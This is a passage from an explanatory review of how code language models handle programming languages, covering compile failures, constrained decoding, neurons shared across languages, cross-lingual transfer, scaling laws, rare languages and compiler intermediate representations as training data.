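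How often generated code fails to compile depends on the language's strictness as well as its rarity. In *Unreliable in Practice?*, Pato Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026) collected failed programs from seven mostly small or older models that had attempted the same 1,651 problems in four languages. Of the 52,669 programs that did not compile, 23,416 were in Rust, whose compiler is especially strict, and 6,996 were in Java. Even the largest models left variables undeclared and omitted imports.

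### Grammar that the decoder supplies

All this evidence concerns what models write when they are free to write anything. Many systems restrict them. In constrained decoding, a separate program checks each token before it becomes part of the output:

1. The software draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities.
2. The checker works out whether the text so far, with this token added, could still grow into a valid program.
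3. If it could not, the software sets the token's probability to zero and draws again.

The third step needs a checker that accepts any text with at least one valid continuation. An ordinary parser won't work because it rejects every unfinished program, including `return x*2+`, which becomes correct when a `1` is added. Such a checker is fairly easy to make for syntax, but for types Mündler and colleagues had to build one that tracks every declared name and its type and searches for ways to reach the required type. For example, in `parseInt(num`, `parseInt` needs text but `num` is a number. A syntax checker would let the model continue with `, 10)`, while the type checker rejects this and allows `.toString()`, which converts the number to text.

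The next table shows how many of 636 programs (four attempts at each of 159 tasks) failed to compile. The middle column assumes a perfect syntax checker that makes every program with a syntax error compile.

| Model | Unrestricted | Perfect syntax checker | Type checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 103 | 92 | 44 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 45 | 41 | 13 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 15 | 13 | 2 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 26 | 25 | 5 |
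| CodeLlama 34B | 86 | 71 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 17 | 17 | 2 |

Only the first column measures what the models learned. A system that checked syntax perfectly during decoding would write programs that parse even if its model had random weights, so well-formed output from a commercial product is evidence about the model only if we know how the product decodes. Mündler and colleagues note that some providers already constrain decoding to guarantee that output follows a given data format.

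Giving a model access to a compiler has a similar effect. *From LLMs to Agents in Programming* (2026) found that models that could compile their code and read the error messages made about 75 percent fewer syntax errors and 87 percent fewer references to undefined names. Without a compiler, syntax errors made up about a third of all errors in that study, far above the 6 percent in TypeScript, so the share varies widely with the models, the language and the way errors are counted.

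The type checker also measures how much grammar the models had learned. It accepted the first token drawn 99.4 percent of the time with Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model, and 99.9 percent with Gemma 2 27B. But programs are long, and a single bad token is enough to make one invalid. The restriction made the median program take 39 to 52 percent longer to produce. When the models wrote from a description, it raised the share of programs that passed their tests by only 3.5 percent in relative terms.

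Some errors remained, mostly because the model never finished its output. In one case, CodeLlama 34B tried to call `.sort` on a number, which has no such method. The checker led it to write `.toString()` instead, and the model kept adding legal operations until it reached the length limit.

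## One model, many programming languages: shared concepts and language-specific parts

A loop that counts from 0 to 9 starts with `for i in range(10):` in Python, `for (int i = 0; i < 10; i++)` in Java and `for i in 0..10` in Rust. A model could store these as three unrelated patterns, or as one concept of a counting loop with three ways of writing it. The comparison with dialects suggests the second arrangement. Even if both predict equally well, the second uses fewer of the model's fixed number of parameters.

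Models trained on human languages seem to move towards the economical arrangement, in which languages share neurons for the same concept. Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, followed the open BLOOM models through training and looked for neurons whose activity predicts that a sentence contains a certain concept, such as a house. The neurons for a concept differed a good deal between languages after 1,000 training steps, but overlapped much more after 400,000. When the researchers used Spanish text to identify concept neurons and manipulated them while the model was writing, the model produced coherent English.

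### Reading a middle layer as if it were the last

To predict a token, a transformer normalises its last hidden state and multiplies it by a matrix W_U, which yields a score for every token in the vocabulary. The hidden states of all layers have the same length, so a researcher can apply the same operation to any layer ℓ:

```
scores(ℓ) = LayerNorm[ h(ℓ) ] · W_U
```

This is the logit lens again, applied to a whole hidden state instead of one head's output. It shows what the model would predict if it stopped at layer ℓ.

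Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, used it on CodeLlama 7B and Llama 3.1 8B while the models translated programs. The prompt had four short snippets with their translations and a fifth for the model to translate. The fifth came from a set of 581 snippets that the website GeeksforGeeks offers in seven languages, which gives 42 translation directions. After each prediction, the researchers inserted the correct token so that a mistake would not affect later predictions. At every layer, they took the ten most probable tokens and looked them up in an English word list and in the keyword lists of 22 programming languages.

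In the first half of the layers, English words and keywords both had probabilities close to zero. From about layer 15 of 32, both rose sharply and were more probable than the correct token, which became more probable than them in later layers. In one example, CodeLlama translated a Java loop into Rust, which writes a range with two dots. The middle layers favoured words such as `range`, `interval` and `until`, none of which is a keyword in Java or Rust. Among the programming languages, the keywords of the output language were the most prominent, followed by those of C++ and C#. The input language had less influence.

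The model seems to use a shared concept of a range and convert it to Rust notation in its late layers. However, the logit lens can only return tokens from the vocabulary, and `if`, `for`, `while` and `return` are both English words and keywords, so we can't tell from this result whether the middle layers are closer to English or to a generic programming language. C++ and C# also have some of the longest keyword lists, so the returned tokens are more likely to match their keywords.

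Kargaran and colleagues also compared hidden states directly. For each pair of languages, they computed how often a snippet's averaged hidden state was more similar to its translation's than to any other snippet's. Just before the last layer, this was true of about 90% of snippets on average. C# matched the other languages best, slightly ahead of Java and the rest of the C family, while JavaScript was the best match for both Python and PHP. The GeeksforGeeks solutions keep the same variable names, and usually the same comments, in every language, so some of this agreement may come from the names rather than the logic.

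### Neurons that are active for one language

If languages share most of the network, few neurons should belong to only one of them. Kargaran and colleagues searched for such neurons with a method that other researchers had developed for human languages, called language activation probability entropy (LAPE). A neuron counts as active when its activation is above zero. The researcher feeds the model text in each language z, records how often the neuron is active, p(z), and computes:

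```
p′(z) = p(z) / (sum of p over all languages)
LAPE  = − Σ p′(z) · log p′(z)
```

The entropy is low if one or two languages account for most of the neuron's activity. Here are three invented neurons, with the entropy in bits:

| Neuron | Python | Java | C# | Go | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 2.00 |
| B | 2% | 2% | 2% | 74% | 0.50 |
| C | 2% | 38% | 38% | 2% | 1.29 |

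Neuron B is a good candidate for a Go neuron. Neuron C responds little to Python and Go, but it can't count as a Java neuron, because removing it would also hurt the model's performance on C#.

Kargaran and colleagues used this method to look for neurons specific to each of eleven programming languages and English. They kept roughly the 1 percent of neurons with the lowest entropy, about 400 per language. They then set each language's neurons to zero and measured the change in perplexity, which is 2 raised to the loss in bits. In Llama 3.1, this mostly raised perplexity on the language whose neurons were removed, and for most languages the gap between it and the others grew as they removed more neurons. The gap stayed small for Java, C#, C++ and HTML, so they could not isolate neurons specific to those languages.

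In CodeLlama, only English had neurons that clearly mattered more to it than to the other languages. Removing more than 12,500 neurons sometimes hurt other languages more than the targeted one. The researchers suspect this is because CodeLlama started from Llama 2 and then trained on 500 billion tokens of mostly code, but they did not test the explanation on other models.

Most low-entropy neurons were in the bottom five layers, with a smaller group in layers 18 to 22. Neurons specific to one programming language were mostly in the top three layers, where the model selects the exact token.

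### Neurons that matter to the loss

Yin, Gu and Shen point out in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* that a neuron can be active on Go code without contributing to the prediction. They first tried using LAPE to find language-specific neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. Removing the supposed Python neurons cut the model's success rate at writing programs only from 46 to 43 percent in Python, but from 41 to 26 percent in JavaScript. Removing the supposed JavaScript neurons raised the success rate in JavaScript.

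Their own measure, the Programming Language Specialization (PLS) score, includes the gradient, which is how much the loss would change if the neuron's activation changed slightly:

```
PLS(n, L) = average over programs s in language L of
            |activation of n on s| × |gradient of the loss on s with respect to that activation|
```

A neuron counts as specific to a language if its score for that language is at least 1.5 times its score for any other and it ranks in the top 1 percent. Fewer than 0.7 percent of Llama's neurons qualified. The researchers zeroed each language's specific neurons, and an equal number of randomly chosen neurons, and tested the model on HumanEval-X, which has the same programming tasks in several languages. The table shows the percentage of tasks that Llama solved within three attempts.

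| Neurons removed | C++ | Java | Python | Go | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 49 | 46 | 35 | 41 |
| 2,290 for C++ | 7 | 32 | 48 | 25 | 31 |
| 2,290 random | 31 | 42 | 37 | 24 | 25 |
| 1,008 for Java | 43 | 27 | 45 | 35 | 46 |
| 1,008 random | 36 | 51 | 46 | 27 | 37 |
| 4,656 for Python | 29 | 37 | 8 | 27 | 9 |
| 4,656 random | 37 | 40 | 38 | 31 | 37 |
| 315 for Go | 38 | 49 | 45 | 4 | 44 |
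| 315 random | 43 | 54 | 48 | 33 | 43 |

Removing 315 neurons chosen to target Go, about one in 4,000, almost ended the model's ability to write Go but barely affected its Java and Python. Yin and colleagues also found 12,087 neurons that were important in every language. Removing them reduced all five scores to zero, whereas removing the same number at random left scores between 8 and 21 percent.

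They also claim that the neurons reflect family relations among programming languages, but the evidence for this is thinner. In Llama, removing the C++ neurons lowered Java's score by ten points more than removing random neurons did, while the other three languages did no worse than in the random condition. In the second model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, Java again fell most, from 77 to 59 percent, which was 18 points below the random condition. But Python, Go and JavaScript also ended 9 to 12 points below it, so the damage was much less specific to Java. The link runs mainly in one direction, because removing Llama's Java neurons hurt C++ less than random removal did. The largest side effect was the drop in JavaScript after removing Llama's Python neurons, but removing Qwen's Python neurons lowered JavaScript only from 98 to 97 percent. A family relation between languages should not depend on the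 model. The random condition is also very noisy, since removing 315 random neurons raised Java by four points.

### Concept layers

Yin and colleagues then looked for layers that represent what a program does rather than how it is written. They replaced the variable names in each function with random strings, kept only the functions that still passed their tests, and measured the cosine similarity between the averaged hidden states of the two versions. They also measured this similarity between versions of a function in different languages. Both similarities were highest in layers 8 to 15 of Llama and layers 31 to 43 of Qwen, which the researchers call concept layers. A linear probe was also least accurate at predicting syntax tree nodes from the hidden states in these layers.

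High similarity is weak evidence by itself, because averaged hidden states could be similar for any two programs. To address this, the researchers ran a second experiment that used the same similarity to decide whether two programs do the same job, which only works if programs that do different jobs are less similar. Layer 9 worked best for Llama, with an F1 score of 0.82, compared with 0.68 when the researchers asked the model directly. Layer 38 worked best for Qwen, with 0.86 compared with 0.77.

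The two studies agree on the broad picture. Languages share most of the network, the middle layers are the least tied to one language, and the top layers turn the result into a particular syntax. They differ on three points:

- **Java.** Kargaran and colleagues could not isolate its neurons, while Yin and colleagues found 1,008 and cut Java's score nearly in half by removing them. One reason is the method, since the PLS score includes a neuron's influence on the loss. Another is that Yin and colleagues did not include C#, so a neuron that serves both Java and C# would count as a Java neuron. Even so, Java lost much less than C++, Python or Go did when they lost their own neurons.
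- **Where languages are most alike.** In Yin and colleagues' data, similarity peaks in the middle of the network. In Kargaran and colleagues' data, alignment keeps rising until just before the last layer. The two measures are different. Cosine similarity asks how close two hidden states are, while the alignment score asks only whether a translation is closer than the alternatives.
- **Where the shared concepts are.** Llama's concept layers end at layer 15, about where English words and keywords first become visible through the logit lens. The model may form a representation of the program first and only then move towards words, but neither study tested this.

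### Transfer between languages

If languages share representations, training on a task in one language should help with the same task in another. The widest test of this is *Cross-lingual Transfer in Programming Languages* (Baltaji, Pujar and colleagues, 2023), which fine-tuned CodeT5, a 220-million-parameter model, on one source language at a time and tested it on up to 41 target languages. The four tasks were recognising programs that do the same thing, repairing code, detecting errors, and naming the kind of algorithm a program uses. The scores below are averages on a scale from 0 to 1.

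| Task | Fine-tuned on the target language | Fine-tuned on another language | Not fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising equivalent programs | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Repairing code | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| Detecting errors | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| Naming the kind of algorithm | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.01 |

The last column makes transfer look better than it is, because the untuned model had never learned the task in any language. Comparing the first two columns is more informative. Identifying what kind of algorithm a program uses transfers almost completely, while repairing code, which requires exact syntax, transfers least.

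Kotlin and JavaScript ranked as the best source languages and C++ as the worst. Kotlin's high rank was surprising because CodeT5's pretraining data did not include it. But the differences behind the ranking are small. Kotlin and C++ scored 0.80 and 0.79 on recognising equivalent programs, 0.78 each on repair, and 0.67 and 0.66 on error detection. They differed clearly only on naming the algorithm, where Kotlin scored 0.50 and C++ 0.44. The researchers ran each combination once.

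They also trained a program to predict the best source language for each target. It did better on every task than a simple rule that picked the language with the closest historical connection. Overlap in keywords and names was the most useful information on average.

More recently, Yun, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to map the families in *Beyond Language Boundaries*. They had GPT-4o write 100 snippets for each of 21 features, such as loops and class definitions, in 19 languages. They then grouped the languages using an embedding model, which gives similar texts similar vectors. C, C++, Java and Swift formed one family, and Python joined Visual Basic and AppleScript in another. Go was the closest to the other languages on average, and Haskell the most distant. Haskell was also among the furthest from English, although Casalnuovo and colleagues had found it somewhat closer to English than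 other programming languages. Such maps therefore depend on the measure.

Yun and colleagues then fine-tuned StarCoderBase, a model with 15.5 billion parameters, on Java or Python and tested it on four languages with less training data. Kotlin and Swift gained more from Java, and AppleScript gained more from Python, as expected from the map. But both source languages improved all four targets, so how closely two languages are related seems to affect how much transfer occurs, rather than whether any occurs.

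### Scaling laws for seven languages

A scaling law predicts a model's loss from its size and its amount of training data. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, fitted one for each of seven languages. They trained 420 models from scratch, covering ten sizes from 0.1 to 3.1 billion parameters and six amounts of data from 2 to 64 billion tokens. The formula is:

```
L(N, D) = (N_c / N)^α_N + (D_c / D)^α_D + L_∞
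```

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and N_c and D_c are constants. The exponents α_N and α_D determine how fast the first two terms shrink as the model and the data grow. L_∞ is the irreducible loss, which would remain with unlimited parameters and data. For example, the law they fitted to their recommended mixture of all seven languages has α_D = 0.69 and α_N = 0.22. Doubling the data shrinks the data term by 38 percent, while doubling the parameters shrinks the size term by 14 percent.

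Python had the largest exponents, and Rust's were notably smaller. A model therefore gains more from extra Python than from extra Rust, where improvement slows after a moderate amount of data. The languages, from lowest to highest irreducible loss, were C#, Java and Rust (about equal), Go, TypeScript, JavaScript and Python.

Yang and colleagues attribute this order to strict types and uniform conventions, which leave a programmer fewer choices. That is plausible, but loss per token also depends on how many tokens are easy to predict. In Java, the example function is `static int f(int x) { return x*2+1; }`. It does the same arithmetic as the Python version but has several more tokens that can be predicted with near certainty. C# may therefore have a lower average loss even if its logic is no easier to learn.

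A second experiment compared a model trained twice on the same 64 billion tokens of a target language with one trained once on those tokens and once on 64 billion tokens of another language. For six of the seven target languages, adding any of the other languages worked better than repeating the data. Java gained the most from C#, which lowered its loss by about 20 percent, though this figure is uncertain because the losses for this pair differ between the paper's text and table. Part of the gain must come from replacing repeated text with new text. The choice of added language also mattered, since JavaScript, TypeScript and Rust each helped Java only a little more than half as much as C# did.

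Python was the exception, as adding JavaScript, TypeScript, C#, Go or Rust made results on Python slightly worse, by about 1 to 3 percent, and only Java helped. Yet adding Python helped the other languages. The sharing is therefore asymmetrical, like the link between C++ and Java neurons in Llama.

In a third experiment, Yang and colleagues put programs next to their translations in the training text, always with Python on one side of the pair. The models became better at translating even between other languages, such as Java and Go, than models trained on the same programs in random order. The researchers think the models use Python as an implicit bridge, a role that compiler representations such as LLVM IR can also play, but they did not look inside the models to check. The pairing had uneven effects on writing code from scratch. With 7 billion parameters, the share of tasks solved rose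 from 14.6 to 32.3 percent in Java but fell from 34.2 to 26.2 percent in Python.

The law for single languages comes from models of up to 3.1 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the exponents may not hold at larger scales. They also did not test any rare languages.

### Rare and invented languages

Sharing concepts across languages would be most useful for a language with little training text, because a model could fill the gaps with what it knows from others. *EsoLang-Bench*, by Sharma and Chopra, tests this with 80 problems that can be solved in any of its languages, including five invented languages. Two of these are Brainfuck, with 2,028 tagged repositories on GitHub, and Shakespeare, with 11, compared with about 685,000 for Python. The best models solved every problem in Python and JavaScript. In the invented languages, no model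 solved more than 11.2 percent, even with the documentation in the prompt and five rounds of interpreter feedback, and every solved problem came from the easiest of four levels. Adding three worked examples raised the average by only 0.8 points.

Those models answered without being able to work in files and run programs freely. Months later, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) tested agents with both abilities on four of the languages, and the results were very different. Vaughan (2026), in *The Metaprogramming Reflex*, lists average solve rates of 99.7 percent for GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, 86.9 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, and 11.3 percent for Kimi K2.5.

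The two strongest agents often wrote Python programs to generate code in the unfamiliar language instead of writing it directly. They did this for Brainfuck and Befunge-98, a language whose programs run in two dimensions, and then debugged the Python. When the researchers prohibited this, scores fell by up to 63 percentage points, according to a later article by Vaughan (2026). Written advice based on this strategy helped weaker agents little, but Python helper code written by Opus, without any solutions in it, helped Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini a great deal.

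Knowledge of algorithms does carry over to a rare language, but in these cases the agent did not apply it by writing the rare language directly. It used a language it knew well to write a translator, much like a compiler.

Form, which physicists use for very long algebraic calculations, is a real language with the same problem. In *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026), none of the models tested, including the 756-billion-parameter GLM-5.2, wrote a syntactically valid program without documentation on two of three benchmarks. On the third, the newer GLM-5.3 completed 46.9 percent of the tasks. According to the paper, this is because the third benchmark's tasks are closer to general symbolic programming, while the others depend on idioms peculiar to Form. The paper concludes that Form hardly appears in the training data. That fits the first two results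 better than the third, since completing almost half of the tasks requires some knowledge of Form's syntax.

*Bridging the Knowledge Void* (2026) takes another approach, giving an agent tools to browse a language's documentation by chapter, search it by meaning, and run code to test what it has learned.

### The preference for Python

Models also favour some languages when they are free to choose. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025) asked models to write the initial code for five projects where speed matters and C, C++ or Rust would be better. Python was the most used language in 23 of 40 cases. Claude 3.5 Haiku and two other models favoured it for four of the five projects.

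The models probably prefer Python because their training data contains a lot of it. Developers rarely publish the makeup of their training data, so outsiders can't check this for most models. The preference is not a reliable sign of skill. Kargaran and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark of competition problems on which most models did better when they answered in C++ than in Python. These models are now old, and the results are weak evidence of which languages current models choose.

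### How far the comparison with dialects holds

The comparison fits control flow and naming well. Loops, branches and function calls have counterparts in nearly every common language, the middle layers respond to them in similar ways, and keywords and names were the best predictors of transfer on average in Baltaji and colleagues' four fine-tuning tasks. It fits types and memory much less well, because there the same line can mean different things. Suppose that `a` is a list of three numbers, and a program sets `b = a`, adds a fourth number to `b`, and asks for the length of `a`:

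| Language | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 4 | `a` and `b` are two names for one list |
| C++, with a vector | 3 | `b` is a separate copy |
| Rust, with a vector | the compiler rejects the program | `b` has taken over the list, so `a` is no longer usable |

A model that treated these three lines as equivalent would be wrong in at least two of the languages. Similarity tests on whole functions can easily miss this mistake, because two programs can share an algorithm and nearly all their words but handle memory differently.

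Types matter more when models have to write code. Baltaji and colleagues later repeated part of their study with Llama 3.3 70B, giving the model three worked examples in one language and asking it to write functions in another. This time the best predictors of success were whether types are written out in both languages and how many literal values, such as numbers and strings, their programs had in common. Memory rules are also a likely reason why code from the models that Pato Nogueira and colleagues studied failed to compile much more often in Rust than in Java.

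## Compiler representations, bytecode and machine code as training data

The line `b = a` makes `b` refer to the same list as `a` in Python but copies the list in C++, and nothing in the line shows which happens. A compiler has to determine which applies, so its output makes the behavior explicit. For the C++ program, that output includes a call to the routine that copies the list. Compiler output can therefore give a model information that source code leaves implicit, and anyone with a compiler can produce it in bulk. But it is long, hard to read and missing much of what the programmer wrote.

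### One function in five forms

Python compiles a function to bytecode before running it. Version 3.12 turns `def f(x): return x*2+1` into seven instructions:

```
RESUME        0
LOAD_FAST     0   (x)
LOAD_CONST    1   (2)
BINARY_OP     5   (*)
LOAD_CONST    2   (1)
BINARY_OP     0   (+)
RETURN_VALUE
```

The bytecode contains only the instructions and the numbers next to them. The tool that prints the listing, called a disassembler, adds the notes in brackets. `RESUME` is for the interpreter's internal use and doesn't affect the result. The other six instructions work on a stack, and with x = 3 they do this:

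| Instruction | Effect | Stack afterwards, newest last |
|---|---|---|
| `LOAD_FAST 0` | adds the value of x | 3 |
| `LOAD_CONST 1` | adds the constant 2 | 3, 2 |
| `BINARY_OP 5` | replaces the two newest values with their product | 6 |
| `LOAD_CONST 2` | adds the constant 1 | 6, 1 |
| `BINARY_OP 0` | replaces the two newest values with their sum | 7 |
| `RETURN_VALUE` | returns the newest value | empty |

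The order of the instructions now represents the expression's structure, in place of the syntax tree. `LOAD_CONST 1` loads a 2 and `LOAD_CONST 2` loads a 1 because the numbers in the instructions are positions in a table of constants that Python stores separately. A model trained on the instructions without the table could not distinguish f from `x*5+9`. Bytecode also changes between Python versions. Python 3.10 had separate instructions for multiplying and adding, and Python 3.14 no longer uses the table for small whole numbers, so a dataset collected over several years mixes several versions of bytecode.

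If x is an integer, Java and C compilers can produce the following for the same function. The LLVM IR is slightly simplified.

```
Java bytecode:    iload_0  iconst_2  imul  iconst_1  iadd  ireturn

LLVM IR:          define i32 @f(i32 %x) {
                    %product = mul nsw i32 %x, 2
                    %sum = add nsw i32 %product, 1
                    ret i32 %sum
                  }

x86-64 assembly:  lea eax, [rdi+rdi+1]
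                  ret

Machine code:     8D 44 3F 01 C3
```

Python's `BINARY_OP` works on any type of value and checks the type when the program runs. Java's `imul` multiplies only 32-bit integers. LLVM IR also gives the type, `i32`, and adds `nsw`, which lets the compiler assume that the result fits into 32 bits, because signed overflow is undefined in C. In the assembly, an optimising compiler has replaced the multiplication with adding x to itself and done the whole calculation in one instruction. `x+x+1` would compile to the same five bytes.

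| Form | What it loses | What it makes explicit |
|---|---|---|
| Python bytecode | comments, layout, the nesting of loops and branches | the order of every operation |
| Java bytecode | the same, and often the names of local variables | the type of each operand |
| LLVM IR | classes and other high-level structure | sizes in bits, every jump, every read and write of memory |
| Machine code | variable names, most types, often function names | registers, addresses and the exact length of each instruction |

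Shimane, Yoda and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation*, point out that optimisation widens the gap between source code and compiled code. A compiler may copy a short function into the places that call it, or write out several rounds of a loop one after another. For this reason, a decompiler, which turns compiled code back into something like source code, generally can't recover the original program and can only construct one that behaves the same way.

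### Aligning languages through a shared representation

C++, Rust, Go and Java all have compilers that can produce LLVM IR, and programs that do the same thing in different languages often have similar IR. According to the bridge hypothesis, a model that learns how each language relates to the IR will also learn how the languages relate to one another. This would be useful because few programs exist in both Java and Rust, but a compiler can pair any Java or Rust program with its IR.

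Szafraniec, Rozière and colleagues (2022), in *Code Translation with Compiler Representations*, tested the hypothesis at Meta. They started from TransCoder, a translation model that learns without any translated examples. It practises filling in masked tokens, restoring damaged functions, and translating a function into another language and back. The researchers added three exercises that use a function paired with its IR:

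1. Fill in masked tokens in the function and its IR, placed side by side.
2. Restore both from a damaged copy.
3. Write the IR, given the function.

The third exercise is the most direct test of the idea. A C++ function that returns 26+16 and another that returns 39+3 have the same IR after optimisation, because the compiler does the sum in advance, and a Go function that returns 42 has nearly the same IR. Training a model to predict the IR therefore encourages it to represent all three functions similarly. The trained model receives only the source code when it translates.

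The researchers counted a translation as correct if it passed a set of tests. They also built a model that translates through the IR alone. A compiler produces the IR, and the model decompiles it into the target language. The table shows the percentage of correct translations, averaged over language pairs.

| Translation | TransCoder | With IR in training | Through the IR alone |
|---|---|---|---|
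| All pairs | 39.8 | 44.2 | 16.4 |
| Into Rust | 17.0 | 21.4 | 7.8 |
| From Rust | 29.6 | 35.3 | 16.3 |
| From C++ | 46.4 | 47.8 | 17.4 |

The average rose by 4.4 points, a relative gain of 11 percent. Rust, which had by far the least training data, gained the most, but translation from C++ to Java and from C++ to Go became slightly worse. These figures come from always taking the most probable next token. The average rose less, from 39.5 without IR to 40.4 with it, when the models instead tracked the five most promising translations in parallel.

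The researchers noticed that the IR helped especially with types. Given a C++ function on signed integers, TransCoder wrote a Rust version that accepted only non-negative numbers, while the model trained with IR correctly used `i32`. So the IR seems to help where source languages differ most in what they leave implicit.

Translating through the IR alone worked badly. Szafraniec and colleagues say this is because compilers for different languages produce different dialects of LLVM IR, and because a decompiler needs a lot of training data in the target language. From Rust, which had little data, to C++, which had plenty, this method scored 22.0 percent, almost the same as TransCoder's 22.4. The IR contains enough information for the job, since their decompiler turned C++ IR back into working C++ in 77.9 percent of cases. RetDec, a conventional decompiler that 24 developers built over seven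 years, did so in 68.75 percent.

Using LLVM IR as a bridge between languages has two practical limits. First, a function must compile to yield IR, and a function taken out of its project usually lacks something it depends on. Szafraniec and colleagues obtained IR for only 3 to 5 percent of their C++, Go and Rust functions. Second, Python, the most common language in many training sets, does not normally compile to LLVM IR. The researchers suggest training on Python bytecode instead, but they did not try it.

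StarCoder2 was also trained on some source code paired with its LLVM IR, to help with less common languages. These pairs were one of many parts of its training data, so the model's overall results can't show how much they helped.

### A model trained mostly on compiler output

*Meta Large Language Model Compiler* (Cummins, Seeker and colleagues, 2024) went much further. Meta's researchers trained the 7 and 13 billion parameter versions of Code Llama on another 401 billion tokens, 85 percent of them compiler output. They compiled the public code that Code Llama had trained on into 432 gigabytes of LLVM IR and 440 gigabytes of assembly, mostly for x86-64 processors. They then trained the models on 145 billion tokens of an exercise called compiler emulation. LLVM's optimiser consists of separate steps, called passes, that a user can run in any order. The researchers applied between 1 and 50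 randomly chosen passes to each program, and the model had to predict the resulting code and its size.

The researchers tested the model on two practical tasks. One was choosing the passes that make a program as small as possible. This is usually done by trial and error, and the researchers' own search took more than 21,000 days of processor time. It produced files 7.1 percent smaller than LLVM's standard setting for small files. The model achieved 77 percent of that saving without compiling anything. In use, the model outputs only a list of passes, which the real compiler then applies. A bad list can therefore produce a larger file, but the model can't write a wrong instruction into the program.

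The other task required the model to write code, turning assembly back into LLVM IR. The model's IR compiled back to assembly in 45 percent of cases, and in 14 percent the new assembly was identical to the original. A correct answer can produce different assembly, since different instructions can do the same thing, so the true share of correct answers lies somewhere between those figures. The model was trained on 546 billion tokens, mostly compiler output, but was still unreliable at writing such output.

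### Valid IR that does the wrong thing

GCC, the other major open-source compiler, has its own IR, called GIMPLE. In *LLM Translation of Compiler Intermediate Representation*, Valenzuela Ramirez, Gutierrez-Gomez and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model, IRIS-14B, to translate GIMPLE into LLVM IR. Such translation would let programmers use the strengths of both compilers. Earlier hand-written translators fell out of use because they had to be changed for every new compiler version.

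The researchers compiled the same C code with both compilers to get about 310,000 pairs of files from GitHub and 13,049 pairs of functions from GNU software. They started from Qwen3-14B and trained it on these pairs for about 35 hours on 60 graphics processors. They tested it on solutions to Codeforces competition problems, which averaged 57 lines of C, and on functions from real projects in the ExeBench collection, which averaged 20. Each translation had to compile and then produce the right outputs.

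| Model | Parameters | Codeforces: compiles | Codeforces: right outputs | ExeBench: compiles | ExeBench: right outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS-14B | 14 billion | 73.2% | 63.3% | 86.9% | 79.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 120 billion | 23.4% | 19.3% | 80.5% | 72.8% |
| Kimi-K2 | 1,000 billion | 13.8% | 10.3% | 68.9% | 48.5% |
| Qwen3-14B, before training | 14 billion | 0.06% | 0.02% | 42.4% | 31.8% |
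| LLM Compiler | 13 billion | 80.9% | 0.45% | 61.8% | 23.2% |

IRIS-14B beat the best other model by 44 points on the Codeforces programs but by only about 6 on ExeBench. The larger gap mainly reflects how badly general models did on longer programs in an unfamiliar format. Valenzuela Ramirez and colleagues compared IRIS-14B only with open models, so the result doesn't show how it would fare against the leading closed ones.

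The last row is the most instructive because LLM Compiler's IR for the Codeforces programs compiled more often than any other model's, yet almost none of it did what it should. A benchmark that only checked whether these outputs compile would have ranked LLM Compiler first. The model had learned much of the grammar of LLVM IR, as expected from its training data, but had no training in GIMPLE.

IRIS-14B tended to fail where the two formats differ. Programs that contain a `struct`, C's way of grouping several values, failed about 35 points more often than programs without one. GIMPLE refers to a struct member by type and leaves its position in memory implicit, while LLVM IR has to compute that position. Programs that manage their own memory had the next largest increase in failures, at 25 to 30 points. IRIS-14B succeeded on more than half of the programs under 50 lines and failed on most longer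 ones.

### Four tests of general models on IR

*Can Large Language Models Understand Intermediate Representations?* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) examined whether models need special training to understand compiler representations. The researchers compiled 164 short C++ programs from HumanEval into LLVM IR and gave them to GPT-4, GPT-3, Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Code Llama without further training. These models are now several generations old, so their scores are out of date, but the kinds of mistakes they made are still informative.

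In the first test, the models had to draw a control-flow graph, which divides a program into blocks that always run from top to bottom and connects them with an arrow for every possible jump. GPT-4 got the whole graph right for 39 of the 164 programs, Gemma 2 for 16 and Code Llama for none. Loops and branches caused many of the errors. Some programs were also too long for the older models to process, because IR takes many more tokens than the source code it comes from.

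The second task was decompiling the IR into C++. GPT-4's code passed all the tests for between 10 and 15 programs, depending on how strongly the compiler had optimised the IR. Between 32 and 38 of its programs ran, but more than half of those failed at least one test. The models sometimes replaced whole `if` statements inside loops with plausible-looking code.

The models did better at summarising the IR in English. GPT-4 averaged 0.63 on METEOR, which measures how closely a text matches a reference on a scale from 0 to 1. Llama 3.1 averaged 0.67 but completed only 81 of the summaries. The models usually identified a function's inputs and outputs but left out details such as what a loop repeats. A summary can match the reference well without those details, so this was the easiest test to do well on.

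The fourth test comes closest to testing whether a model understands a program's meaning. The models received a program and a list of statements about what it returns, and had to follow the execution to decide which statements were true. Jiang and colleagues ran the test on the IR and on the original C++. This table shows the share of programs for which a model got every statement right.

| Model | C++ source | LLVM IR |
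|---|---|---|
| Code Llama | 80% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 | 73% | 19% |
| GPT-4 | 72% | 36% |
| Gemma 2 | 61% | 20% |
| GPT-3 | 16% | 4% |

The two versions of each program do the same thing, so a model that worked out what a program does should have scored about the same on both. Judging by the researchers' logs, the models instead typically described the execution in five to seven large steps without following the instructions. For example, one program removes odd-length strings from a list and sorts the rest, and the model recognised the sorting but skipped the removal. In 35 of the 164 cases, GPT-4 guessed from a function's name or from the pattern of the expected results. The statements came from HumanEval's own tests, which a correct program passes, so a model could also raise its score by assuming that the program was correct. Source code makes both shortcuts easier, so part of the gap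 may come from the IR having fewer hints rather than being harder to follow.

### How little is known about bytecode

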